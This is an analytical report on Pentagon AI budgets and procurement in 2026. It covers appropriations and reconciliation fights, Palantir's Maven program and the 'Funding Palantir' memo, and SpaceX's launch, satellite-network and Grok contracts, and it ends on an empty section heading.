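Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, argues that the war threatened the AI program it was supposed to showcase. In June Trump told the government to adopt AI faster, in an executive order and a national security memorandum that applies to the whole national security establishment. But the Pentagon's dedicated appropriation for software is still a limited pilot, so a military headquarters that wants a planning tool generally has to use the operations account. The war had used up much of that account by early summer. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, said the Navy's 2026 budget was not prepared for Epic Fury and the Navy was already cutting exercises, flight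 hours and instruction for recruits. Such shortages normally come in September, at the end of the fiscal year.

Lackey argues that the supplemental would help the account overall but set aside nothing for software, and that commanders under pressure would spend the money on whatever seemed most urgent. Lackey wants Congress to add an explicit line for AI software.

Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to several combatant commands, and the article discloses this interest. A budget line reserved for such software would help Onebrief even if its competitors won some of the orders.

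The first half of the argument, that the readiness accounts are short, looks right. Senate appropriators, who have no product to sell, found the same. Their November draft includes $1.7 billion for an expected fuel shortfall in 2027 and $1.9 billion in flexible funding for unfunded needs.

It is less certain that software was cut too. Caudle described cuts to training and flying, and a commander who has just used planning software in a war might well cut other things first. Keeping an existing subscription is also easier than starting a new one. If money for software was tight, that probably hurt small firms waiting for a first order more than Palantir, whose software had become hard to give up because of the war.

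The new fiscal year brought only partial relief. The account refilled on 1 October, but at the 2026 level, and the fighting continued.

### What the Senate appropriators saved

In mid-November the Senate's defense appropriators produced their own bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). According to its notice, it is a draft that Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote for debate and amendment. The Senate has not passed it, but it is the most detailed evidence so far of which AI programs the appropriators would fund without reconciliation.

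The draft provides $1.073 trillion, about $25 million less than the request for the same accounts. The committee put $92 billion more into priorities such as munitions, drones and missile defense than the administration's discretionary request did, so it must have taken a similar amount from other programs. Part of that came from shipbuilding, where the draft would pay for several ships and submarines in installments and use the money this frees for munitions and other needs.

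The draft includes nearly $69 billion for items the administration wanted to fund through reconciliation. *Defense, 2027*, the summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists most of it: $40.6 billion for new multiyear missile contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters, $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force. These total about $61 billion, which leaves at most about $8 billion for everything else in the reconciliation request, including the AI Arsenal.

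| Program, $ billions | Requested through reconciliation | Moved into the Senate draft | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear missile contracts | 43.4 | 40.6 | 93% |
| Golden Dome (main fund) | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| AI Arsenal | 46.0 | at most about 8 | at most 17% |
| DAWG | 53.6 | 3.0 | 6% |

The appropriators preserved nearly all of the funding for missiles but very little of the funding for autonomy. Lockheed Martin and RTX, two of the traditional contractors, make the nine types of missile in the first row. Newer suppliers have a better chance of winning contracts from a smaller item, the $1.9 billion for "new entrant" munitions such as low-cost cruise missiles.

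DAWG would get less than requested but far more than it received in 2026. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the office would have about $4 billion, roughly 18 times its 2026 funding. The gap between the draft and the request is smaller if the requested money was meant to last five years, as Todd Harrison says. The committee would spread its drone and counter-drone money across the services so that adapting to drones remains a joint priority.

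The draft bill's $9.4 billion for Golden Dome is less than the $17.1 billion requested, and *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) treats it as a cut. But less than $1 billion of the request was in the part of the budget that Congress was likely to pass. The committee argued that reliance on reconciliation "threatens" the program. A company building satellites for Golden Dome would probably prefer $9.4 billion in an annual bill to a $17.1 billion request that depends mostly on a reconciliation bill that may never pass.

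The committee made the same argument about the whole budget. Companies build factories when they expect orders every year, so steady funding does more for production than a single large payment. The administration wanted to start multiyear missile contracts with one-time money, which the committee called "at best, a contradiction in terms". It also pointed out that the Pentagon had been slower to spend reconciliation money than ordinary appropriations.

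Hegseth defends the $1.5 trillion with almost the same reasoning. On 5 December he told a defense forum in California that this was "a bare minimum" for munitions, drones, ships and AI, and that without the resources "the companies will not invest". Both he and the committee want to persuade suppliers that demand will last. The committee's argument is more convincing, because the total would fall by more than $200 billion in 2028 under the administration's own plan.

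### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Cohen's *BGOV Budget* (2026) describes this as their biggest midterm gain in nearly 70 years. The new Congress meets on 3 January, and Hakeem Jeffries is expected to become speaker of the House.

This nearly ended the chance of Congress approving the $350 billion. A party can use reconciliation only if it controls both chambers, and Air & Space Forces Magazine had predicted in June that Democrats would block any such bill if they won even one. Republicans kept their majorities until January, but Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said in late November that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. He expected a final defense total closer to $1 trillion, according to *Coons* (Beinart, 2026).

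A $1 trillion budget would be much larger than the Pentagon's $858 billion in regular funding for 2026. But the Pentagon had about $1.01 trillion that year including reconciliation, so its overall budget would hardly grow. Appropriators would also have to cut tens of billions of dollars from their November draft, and new funding for DAWG and Golden Dome would compete with funding for missiles that both parties want.

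Russ Vought, the White House budget director, conceded in early December that the plan had to change but said the $1.5 trillion could still come "in two chunks", one before January and one the year after. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the total unrealistic (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). Harrison, who is not in Congress but knows the budget well, gave even the $1.15 trillion in regular funding a "zero" chance (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). He may be too pessimistic, since House and Senate appropriators have both written bills at about that level, but neither bill has yet had to win Democratic votes on the Senate floor.

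The negotiations in December were about a much smaller sum. Hurst, now the Pentagon's comptroller, said the department needed $45 billion for munitions in a year-end deal. Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, led a proposal to provide money for munitions but bar the Pentagon from funding offensive operations against Iran unless Congress approves them. Many Republicans were open to this trade, though some disliked the details, and the White House had not said whether it would agree. The proposal would let Democrats who oppose the war vote to replace the missiles used in it. There is no comparable bargain for the AI Arsenal, and a deal limited to munitions would not fund it.

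The White House has also sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants in the next stopgap. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the list includes Golden Dome, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that it includes a "Trump battleship". Without exceptions for key programs, the planned increase in munitions production could also be delayed.

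As of 7 December, the two chambers were pursuing different plans. Thune wanted to combine a stopgap funding bill lasting into early 2027 with the authorization act, a farm bill and other measures, because the Senate lacked time to pass them separately. He said the authorization act had "come together" and could pass if attached to a larger bill. House leaders preferred to pass a separate stopgap lasting until 19 March and leave the other bills unresolved, and the conservative House Freedom Caucus called the Senate package "a mess". Senate leaders canceled a procedural vote planned for that evening. Trump threatened to withdraw troops from several continents and stop aid to Ukraine if the government shut down.

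If Congress adopts the House's date, the Pentagon will operate at 2026 funding levels for almost half of fiscal 2027. It could not use regular appropriations to start the AI Arsenal before spring unless lawmakers grant an exception.

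## What does the Pentagon buy from Palantir?

A stopgap budget harms Palantir less than it harms most newer suppliers, because the military already pays for Palantir's software. The company has worked for American national security agencies since 2008, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. By March 2026, every combatant command used Maven, Palantir's best-known military product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

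### What Palantir sells, and how it charges

Palantir's software combines data that an organization keeps in separate systems. A military headquarters may have satellite images in one program, radar tracks in another and fuel stocks in a third. Palantir's engineers connect these systems so that staff can search all the data, see it on one map and pass tasks to each other. The software runs on top of other companies' AI, as The Information points out, and Maven has used Anthropic's Claude. Palantir doesn't build large language models itself. Its business needs little equipment. In the first half of 2026, its operations generated $2.1 billion in cash, and its capital spending was only $22 million.

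The Pentagon buys software licenses, engineering work and computing from Palantir. A license gives users access to the software for a set period. In June 2025, the Army placed a fixed-price order for five months of licenses, worth up to $14.9 million, according to the contract database HigherGov. That is about $3 million a month. Palantir's engineers, often placed with the customer, connect new data sources and turn a staff's procedures into steps in the software. The computing is mostly rented cloud capacity.

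The Pentagon's budget for Maven and related programs covers all of these, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*. The budget also pays other companies to write applications that run on Maven. So some of the money in budget lines labeled "Maven" goes to cloud providers and outside developers.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could find objects and people in drone video, which analysts otherwise had to watch for hours. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over, according to Tom's Hardware. Palantir says the system now takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, radar and intercepted signals.

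DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes a demonstration of the current version of the Maven Smart System by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, at a Palantir event in March 2026. Stanley began with a map that combined several data feeds. With a few mouse clicks, a user could mark an object on it as a "detection" and send it into a workflow. The software then helped work out courses of action, including which aircraft or weapon was best placed to strike the target. The user could choose one and pass it on for execution without leaving the program. Stanley said that commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems to do this.

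Maven can also summarize intelligence reports, and it includes tools that let people with little programming experience build simple applications, according to Breaking Defense. By September the military was using it for logistics, supply chains, unit readiness and budget data as well, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Stanley said the war had shown a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions stockpile.

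A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the March demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" and that viewers wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. The official said a program that displays information and suggests targets for people to review is "fundamentally different" from a command-and-control platform, which the military uses to direct attacks. The Pentagon declined to say whether Maven would become the center of its command-and-control network.

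The name Maven refers to both a Pentagon project and a Palantir product. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, took over much of the original project and made it a program of record in 2023. The 2026 decision described below concerns the Palantir product, the Maven Smart System, which military staffs use.

### The agreements before the war

Palantir sued the Army in 2016 and won (Axios, *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak*, 2025). The Army has since become one of the company's most important customers.

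| Date | Buyer | Agreement | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Army | Software to predict repairs and manage supplies | $85 million |
| 2023 | Army | AI research and development | $250 million |
| 2024 | Army | Trucks equipped to process intelligence and find targets | $178 million |
| May 2024 | Defense Department | Maven, for five years | $480 million ceiling |
| May 2025 | Defense Department | Higher ceiling for the same Maven contract, through 2029 | Nearly $1.3 billion ceiling |
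| July 2025 | Army | Enterprise agreement, for ten years | Up to $10 billion |
| Late 2025 | Navy | ShipOS, software for shipbuilding | Probably $448 million |

Palantir beat RTX for the $178 million truck contract. It delivers the vehicles with Anduril, Northrop Grumman and L3Harris, so only part of that money pays for Palantir's software.

The first Maven contract initially covered five combatant commands, including the one that later ran Operation Epic Fury. A year later, nine months before the war, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by about $800 million, saying it expected demand to grow.

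The Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir merged 75 contracts into one, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Palantir Lands $10 Billion Army Software and Data Contract*. It removed some contract fees and was meant to speed up buying. The $10 billion ceiling allows an average of up to $1 billion a year, not all of it new business.

The Army signed this agreement in 2025, seven months before the first strikes on Iran, but some reports from August 2026 make it look like a wartime award. Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) mentions "a July award" without giving the year, and SamSearch's *U.S. Army Awards Palantir $10 Billion Enterprise Agreement for Data Modernization* (2026) presents it as current news.

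ShipOS applies the Maven approach to shipyards. *Palantir lifts 2025 outlook with $1.18B Q3 revenue, secures $10B Army deal*, an investor website's review of 2025, lists a $448 million Navy "logistics deal" that is very likely ShipOS, though the description is imprecise.

These ceilings add up to a little over $12 billion, but obligations are much lower. Since 2024, all federal agencies together, military and civilian, have obligated $3.2 billion to Palantir, according to GovTribe, a contract tracker cited by Defense One. Roughly half of that came through contracts awarded without competition.

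Palantir also leads in sales through the "commercial solutions opening", a newer method that simplifies buying innovative commercial technology, but the sums are small. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) counted $27 million in unclassified obligations to the company in fiscal 2025. That was 40% of what the Pentagon spent this way, so the total was less than $70 million.

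### Maven becomes a program of record

On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. He wrote that this would provide "stable funding and resourcing". DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* details the four-page memo.

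The new status puts Maven in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said Maven was now "in as permanent a position as a program can get".

The order also moved Maven's administration and oversight from the NGA to a program office under Stanley. The Pentagon's research and engineering office took over the NGA's job of authorizing the system to operate. All Maven contracts were to move to the Army's enterprise agreement. Feinberg asked for a plan that might later place Maven under a new office for the department's command-and-control network, with a manager who reports directly to the department's top leadership.

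Feinberg argued that the change would bring rigorous testing and clear accountability. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the main benefit was signaling to the Army, Navy and other services that they should start organizing formal training and enough computing for Maven. She said they hadn't done so because it wasn't a program of record. But she thought the status itself "wasn't necessary". She said Maven had grown quickly because it had "very little structure", and she worried that the new bureaucracy could stifle it.

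The former senior official was more concerned about dependence on one supplier. If Palantir succeeds in making Maven the platform that everything else runs on, "that would lock them in for a decade". The official still favored the reorganization because accountability seemed to have been missing.

The worry about lock-in looks well founded. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). As Maven replaces older systems, commands can no longer easily go back to them. Paying other companies to write applications for Maven brings in some competition, but it also gives those companies a reason to want Palantir's platform to stay in use.

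The Pentagon could change suppliers more easily if it could measure how well Maven performs. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has the data to evaluate AI systems that companies own.

DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether the transition might disrupt their work during a war. Northern Command expected no problems. Central Command, which was fighting the war, referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security.

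### The request for 2027

The Pentagon's budget summary gives no separate figure for Maven, but more detailed documents, which DefenseScoop examined in May, show how quickly the department wants spending on it to rise. They place it in a program called Mission Command Applications:

| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications |
|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million |
| 2026 | More than $240 million |
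| 2027 (request) | More than $2 billion |
| 2028–2031 (planned) | More than $1.9 billion a year |

More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request is for wider access to Maven, as part of an effort to equip headquarters with AI. Another $60 million is for a browser-based command center for units with poor connections. The Pentagon attributed the increase to Maven's change from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record.

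The one-year request for Maven is larger than the ceiling of its entire contract, which is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Moving Maven to the Army's $10 billion agreement made room for the planned spending. Even that agreement could run short of room, because Mission Command Applications would cost at least $9.6 billion from 2027 to 2031 and the Army has other uses for the agreement. Either the Pentagon will raise the ceiling or a good part of the money will go to other companies.

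If the stopgap holds funding near its 2026 level, the program will get about an eighth of what the Pentagon requested. Commands can also pay for Maven from their own operations accounts, but the war has strained those accounts.

At least one agency has so far refused to buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency has spent eight years developing its own system, called MARS, to replace one from the Cold War era. In a formal protest reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Palantir argued that the agency was wasting taxpayers' money, and breaking the law, by not considering commercial software. The company made a similar argument in its 2016 lawsuit against the Army. The argument is somewhat persuasive when a government project has taken eight years, though Palantir would benefit if the agency gave up. A senior national security official told Axios that the White House wanted any company to be able to compete.

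### The "Funding Palantir" memo

Competition was the main issue in August, when a second Feinberg memo became public. The one-page memo, dated 4 August, had the subject line "Funding Palantir". Federal News Network obtained it, and *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026) quoted its main passages.

Feinberg told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its comptroller to "fund up to $243.9M for Palantir services through March 31, 2027". He also told them to work with the Army, Navy and Air Force departments on funding options from April 2027 to the end of 2028, "as needed". He justified this by writing that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its large contractors understand delays in making and maintaining "critical munitions and delivery vehicles", and that this had already led to improvements.

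Feinberg didn't name a product or say which part of the budget the money would come from. The reference to production delays suggests factory software rather than Maven. Palantir sells a manufacturing system called Warp Speed that would fit that description, but the Pentagon wouldn't confirm what it was buying.

The sum is about as large as the 2026 budget for Mission Command Applications, the program that includes Maven. The missing funding source is also a practical problem because the period covers the last two months of fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2027. A stopgap funding bill that bars new programs may be in force for all of those six months in fiscal 2027.

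In the memo, Feinberg set an upper limit and instructed officials to find money, but neither step obligates any money, so Defense One's description of it as a "pledge to pay" Palantir goes too far. It isn't certain that the memo was final. Vincent reported that Feinberg had issued it, while Jamison (2026) called it a draft in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*. According to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*, a source who described the memo to The Register, a technology news site, couldn't say whether the deal had been completed.

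Critics asked why Feinberg had chosen the supplier first. Federal agencies normally have to let companies compete for contracts. They can skip this for reasons such as urgency, national security or the lack of any other suitable supplier, but a contracting officer must justify the exception in writing. Feinberg cited none of these reasons. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight said the memo could be read as a request for ideas from subordinates. But he thought the memo's omission of the legal requirement suggested that the people who wrote it either didn't know about the requirement or saw no need to repeat it.

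Others pointed to Palantir's political connections. Peter Thiel, its co-founder and chairman, is a major Trump donor and close to Vice President JD Vance. The Next Web found no evidence that Feinberg has a personal financial interest, since his disclosures list no Palantir holding.

The Pentagon replied that the memo was "standard practice". An official told Vincent that the department "routinely issues similar funding and planning memos" about many companies, and linked this one to Business Operators for National Defense, a program that brings executives into military procurement. The official declined to name another company covered by such a memo. Palantir didn't comment.

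The Pentagon may well be right that such memos are common, and it could show this by releasing one or two others. That wouldn't answer Williams, though, because even a routine memo can lead to a purchase that needs a written justification. The Army's enterprise agreement may offer a way around this problem, since it already sets terms with Palantir and officials could probably place orders under it without a new competition.

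Awards without competition made up 14.8% of federal contract awards in the first half of 2026, up from 12.6% a year earlier, according to Defense One.

### Government revenue before and during the war

Palantir reports its US government revenue every quarter. The figures come from Benzinga (2025) for the third quarter of 2025, SamSearch for the first quarter of 2026 and Defense One for the second quarter of 2026. The last row is an estimate.

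| Quarter | US government revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $486 million | 52% | Before the war |
| January–March 2026 | $687 million | 84% | War began on 28 February |
| April–June 2026 | $809 million | 90% | Ceasefire from 7 April |
| July–September 2026 | About $800 million to $985 million | About 65% to 103% | Heavy strikes resumed in July |

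The estimate rests on results Palantir published on 2 November. Total revenue rose 96% to $2.31 billion, and sales to American companies exceeded sales to the US government for the first time (Dina, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, 2026). Those commercial sales grew 148% (6ix, *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026), which puts them at about $985 million, so US government sales must have been lower than that. The bottom of the range assumes that sales outside the United States, about $300 million a year earlier, grew by no more than about 75%.

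Palantir's government revenue grew much faster in 2026 than in the autumn of 2025, but most of the acceleration had happened by the first quarter, which included only one month of war. Palantir also spreads revenue from a subscription over its term, so a large order in March would have added little to that quarter's figure. Its commercial customers increased their spending even faster than the government did.

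Palantir's "US government revenue" also includes sales to civilian agencies, so a rise in that figure can come partly from civilian contracts. The company works for the Department of Homeland Security and the Internal Revenue Service, and in April 2026 it signed a $300 million agreement with the Agriculture Department, according to GovCon Wire.

It is also impossible to tell how much of Palantir's US government revenue comes from Maven. That revenue was about $1.5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than six times the full-year budget for Mission Command Applications. Even if Palantir had received that entire budget, most of its government revenue would have come from other sources, including Army contracts, civilian agencies, classified work and commands that bought Maven with their own money.

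Public contract records probably miss a good deal of the Pentagon's spending on Palantir, because they leave out classified contracts and may not show sales made through other contractors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, citing a Brennan Center analysis, reports that the Defense Department has paid Palantir "at least" $1.4 billion since 2008. Palantir reported more US government revenue than that in the first six months of 2026 alone, though civilian work explains some of the difference.

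## What does the Pentagon buy from SpaceX?

SpaceX is much larger than Palantir, and the military accounts for a smaller part of its business. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) puts its revenue for July to September at $14.6 billion, more than six times Palantir's. The Pentagon pays SpaceX to launch satellites, to carry military communications and, since May 2026, to build satellites that track aircraft. It also uses Grok, a family of language models that SpaceX acquired when it bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Of these, only Grok is AI in the ordinary sense, and it probably brings in the least money.

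SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, raising about $75 billion. It priced them at $135 on 11 June, according to SpaceX's *Investor Updates* (2026), and they began trading the next day. The prospectus it had to publish, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the best public figure for its government business. US federal agencies provided about one-fifth of its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, or roughly $3.7 billion. That includes NASA and other civilian agencies, so the Pentagon's share is smaller.

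The prospectus also describes how SpaceX acquired its AI business. Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, bought the social network X on 28 March 2025. SpaceX then bought xAI on 2 February 2026, less than four weeks before the war began. Because Musk controlled all three companies, SpaceX restated its earlier accounts as if they had already been one business. Its reported 2025 revenue therefore includes $3.2 billion from an "AI segment" that it did not own at the time, and some of that revenue came from X.

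### Launches

The National Security Space Launch program puts military and spy satellites into orbit. SpaceX flew 11 of the program's 12 medium and heavy missions in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

The largest launch award of the past two years came before the war, in April 2025, when the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of its most demanding missions, with an expected value of about $5.9 billion. Two smaller orders followed in December 2025 for the Space Development Agency, a part of the Space Force that buys large numbers of small satellites. One was worth up to $254.8 million, according to HigherGov's *FA881124DB003-FA881126FB001*, and the other up to $163.0 million, according to HigherGov's *FA881124DB003-FA881126FB002*. SpaceX won both orders in open competition. Their prices are fixed, so SpaceX has to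 absorb any cost overruns.

On 29 July 2026 the Space Force announced another $1.6 billion for 18 Falcon 9 launches, or about $89 million each. Aviation Week's *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats* (2026) reports that the rockets will carry sensing and targeting satellites. The launches are ordinary transport, though the satellites may well use AI.

The Pentagon relied on SpaceX for 11 of its 12 big launches in one year and would have trouble replacing it quickly. But SpaceX also wants to use its rockets to put AI data centers into orbit, starting as early as 2028. It warned investors that, partly for this reason, it "may prioritize our own launch payloads over additional U.S. government contracts".

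### Communications

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had about 9,600 satellites in orbit in March 2026. Starshield is a secure network that SpaceX designed for government customers and national security work.

SpaceX doesn't report military sales of either one separately. Its "enterprise and government" sales more than doubled to $1.81 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but that figure also includes sales to airlines, several of which had just started using Starlink on their planes.

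In the same quarter, Starshield won more than $6 billion in multiyear US government contracts, according to SpaceX (2026). This sum is the value of work that SpaceX will do over several years and is not part of the quarter's $1.8 billion in sales, which Fortune (2026) mentions in the same sentence.

Two Space Force awards account for most of the $6 billion. The Space Force gave SpaceX nearly $2.3 billion on 27 May for the Space Data Network Backbone and nearly $4.2 billion two days later for aircraft-tracking satellites (Wolfe, 2026, *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI*).

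The Backbone is a group of low-orbit satellites that pass data to each other by laser, so the data can come down wherever the military needs it. Without such links, a satellite may have to wait until it passes over a ground station to send down its data. *A Closer Look at the USSF's Space Data Network Backbone* (Host, 2026) describes the Backbone as a secure, high-capacity link for important weapon systems, including Golden Dome.

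This network is SpaceX's clearest role in Golden Dome. The role grew in September, when the Space Force gave the company "architectural design authority" over the network, according to SatNews' *Space Force Grants SpaceX Architectural Design Authority* (2026). A company with that authority normally decides how the parts of a system fit together. If other companies' satellites have to connect to the Backbone, those companies will probably have to follow SpaceX's design. The Pentagon would then depend on SpaceX for the network much as it depends on Palantir for Maven.

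### Satellites that find targets

The $4.2 billion award is for the first satellites in a program called space-based airborne moving target indication, or SB-AMTI. They are meant to find and follow aircraft from orbit. Radars on the ground cannot detect low-flying aircraft beyond the horizon. Radar planes such as the E-7 can detect aircraft much farther away, but they have to fly within a few hundred kilometers of their targets, where an enemy may be able to shoot them down.

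Other satellites track missiles by their heat. In July 2026 the Space Development Agency ordered 36 more of these for Golden Dome from two companies, for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). SpaceX launches many of the agency's satellites, so it can earn money from them even when another company builds them.

Analysts count SpaceX as a defense AI company largely because of what happens to the data from satellites like these. Suppose that a cruise missile is flying low over a desert at 900 kilometers an hour:

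1. A satellite's sensor picks up the missile along with everything around it, and software has to separate the one moving object from the ground below.
2. The satellite is itself moving at more than seven kilometers a second and will be out of range within minutes. Another satellite takes over, and software has to work out that both are looking at the same missile.
3. The software combines the detections into a "track", an estimate of where the missile is, how fast it is going and where it will be next.
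4. The Backbone carries the track to a headquarters or an air defense battery.
5. At the headquarters, the track can appear in a program such as Maven, where staff decide how to respond.

The missile covers 15 kilometers every minute. If the track takes two minutes to arrive and the missile has turned in the meantime, the interceptor could be searching 30 kilometers from where the missile is. People can't compare thousands of detections that quickly, so software has to do it. Maven can only suggest targets that a sensor has found.

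This makes SpaceX an important supplier to military AI, but much of the work in the middle steps doesn't need AI. Engineers have used statistical methods to join radar detections into tracks since the 1960s. Newer machine-learning methods can help tell a missile from a decoy or a flock of birds, but the sensor, spacecraft and launch likely account for most of a tracking satellite's cost.

The new aircraft-tracking satellites were also not used in the 38-day campaign, because the Space Force ordered them more than seven weeks after the April ceasefire.

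| Date | Purchase | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 28 national security launches | About $5.9 billion | Expected value of orders over several years |
| July 2025 | Language models from xAI | $200 million | Ceiling |
| December 2025 | Two launch orders for the Space Development Agency | $417.8 million | Maximum value of fixed-price orders |
| 27 May 2026 | Space Data Network Backbone | $2.29 billion | Multiyear contract value |
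| 29 May 2026 | First aircraft-tracking satellites | Nearly $4.2 billion | Multiyear contract value |
| 29 July 2026 | 18 Falcon 9 launches | $1.6 billion | Announced award |

None of these figures shows how much the government has paid. As SpaceX told investors, the government usually funds a large program in stages. This matters for the Backbone because nearly all of Golden Dome's 2027 money was in the reconciliation request.

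### Grok in the military

In July 2025, xAI and three other AI model makers each won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. SpaceX bought xAI seven months later and now sells Grok to government customers under the name xAI Gov.

The most detailed public account of how the military uses Grok comes from a lawsuit over a power plant. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) describes a court statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Stanley wrote that Grok runs inside Maven, where it supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". He credited it with helping US forces deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days of the war.

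The number of strikes is believable, since it works out to about 500 a day and the average over the whole campaign was 340. But Stanley didn't explain what Grok did for any of those targets. It could have proposed them or summarized reports that a person then read. Maven has also used Anthropic's Claude, so Claude may have done some of the work he described. He was also writing in support of a motion to protect Grok's power supply, which gave him a reason to stress Grok's importance.

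Stanley also disclosed that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and he equated the total to as many as six million pages of text. At an illustrative commercial price of $5 per million tokens, this would cost about $10,000 a day, or less than $4 million a year. A secure government version surely costs more, but even at ten times the price, it would be under $40 million a year. Stanley's token count seems to cover all the models in Maven.

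### How much of SpaceX's government business is AI?

Very little of what the Pentagon buys from SpaceX is AI, if AI means language models. Even if xAI had received its full $200 million in 2025, that would have been only about 5% of the roughly $3.7 billion that SpaceX and xAI together earned from federal agencies. The real share was almost certainly lower, because the $200 million is a ceiling. Classified contracts could raise the share, but they would have to be large to change it much.

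How much of the Pentagon's spending on SpaceX counts as AI depends on whether satellites that feed targeting software are included. The three Space Force awards of 2026 total about $8.1 billion, and the aircraft-tracking satellites account for just over half of that. Some analysts would add the Backbone, which brings the share to about 80%. But if feeding targeting software makes a satellite an AI purchase, a radar plane would be one too. The narrower definition, which excludes the satellites, seems more useful, although Maven and similar programs depend heavily on them.

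SpaceX does have a large AI business, which may be another reason for the label. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that its AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than half the company's total and well ahead of Starlink's. The Pentagon had little to do with this growth. SpaceX mostly rents out processors in its data centers to other AI companies, and these rentals produced almost all of its AI revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Anthropic alone agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or $15 billion a year, which is about four times what all federal agencies combined paid SpaceX and xAI in 2025.

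### The Mississippi data centers

SpaceX's largest data centers are in Memphis, Tennessee, and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gas turbines in Southaven supply some of their electricity, and opponents have gone to court over the turbines.

The opponents argue that the company ran the turbines without the required permits and is polluting the surrounding area. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and can make asthma worse. Under the Clean Air Act, a company generally needs a permit before it builds a large source of air pollution. The permit process lets regulators require pollution controls and gives nearby residents a chance to object before the plant starts running.

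SpaceX told investors in June that it had obtained the permits. It also said it couldn't predict how the cases would end and that losing the turbines would hurt its AI business. The permits help its argument for keeping the turbines on, but they may not settle whether the company ran the turbines legally before it had the permits.

The Justice Department sided with the company and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that national security requires the data centers. It filed Stanley's statement about Operation Epic Fury in support. According to Terrill, Stanley reasoned that xAI would lose capacity to train new versions of Grok without the power plant, and that the Pentagon's ability to "keep pace with adversaries" would suffer if Grok stopped improving.

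This concern has some basis, because SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at its data centers in Memphis and Southaven, and a sudden loss of power could have delayed it. But SpaceX's prospectus makes the danger look smaller. The company was renting about 325,000 processors at the two sites to Anthropic. It told investors that it still had enough capacity for its own models and could take rented capacity back if needed. Either side can also end the rental agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months. If its electricity supply fell, SpaceX could therefore protect Grok by renting out fewer processors. That would cost the company a lot of rental income, but it would not be a military problem.

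Stanley's account of the war is also about a version of Grok that the military already had. It shows that the Pentagon finds the model useful, but not that future versions depend on these particular turbines. The national security argument seems more relevant to what a court should order if the opponents win. A judge who accepted it could impose fines or require better pollution controls and still let the turbines run.

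## What does the Pentagon buy from OpenAI and other makers of language models?

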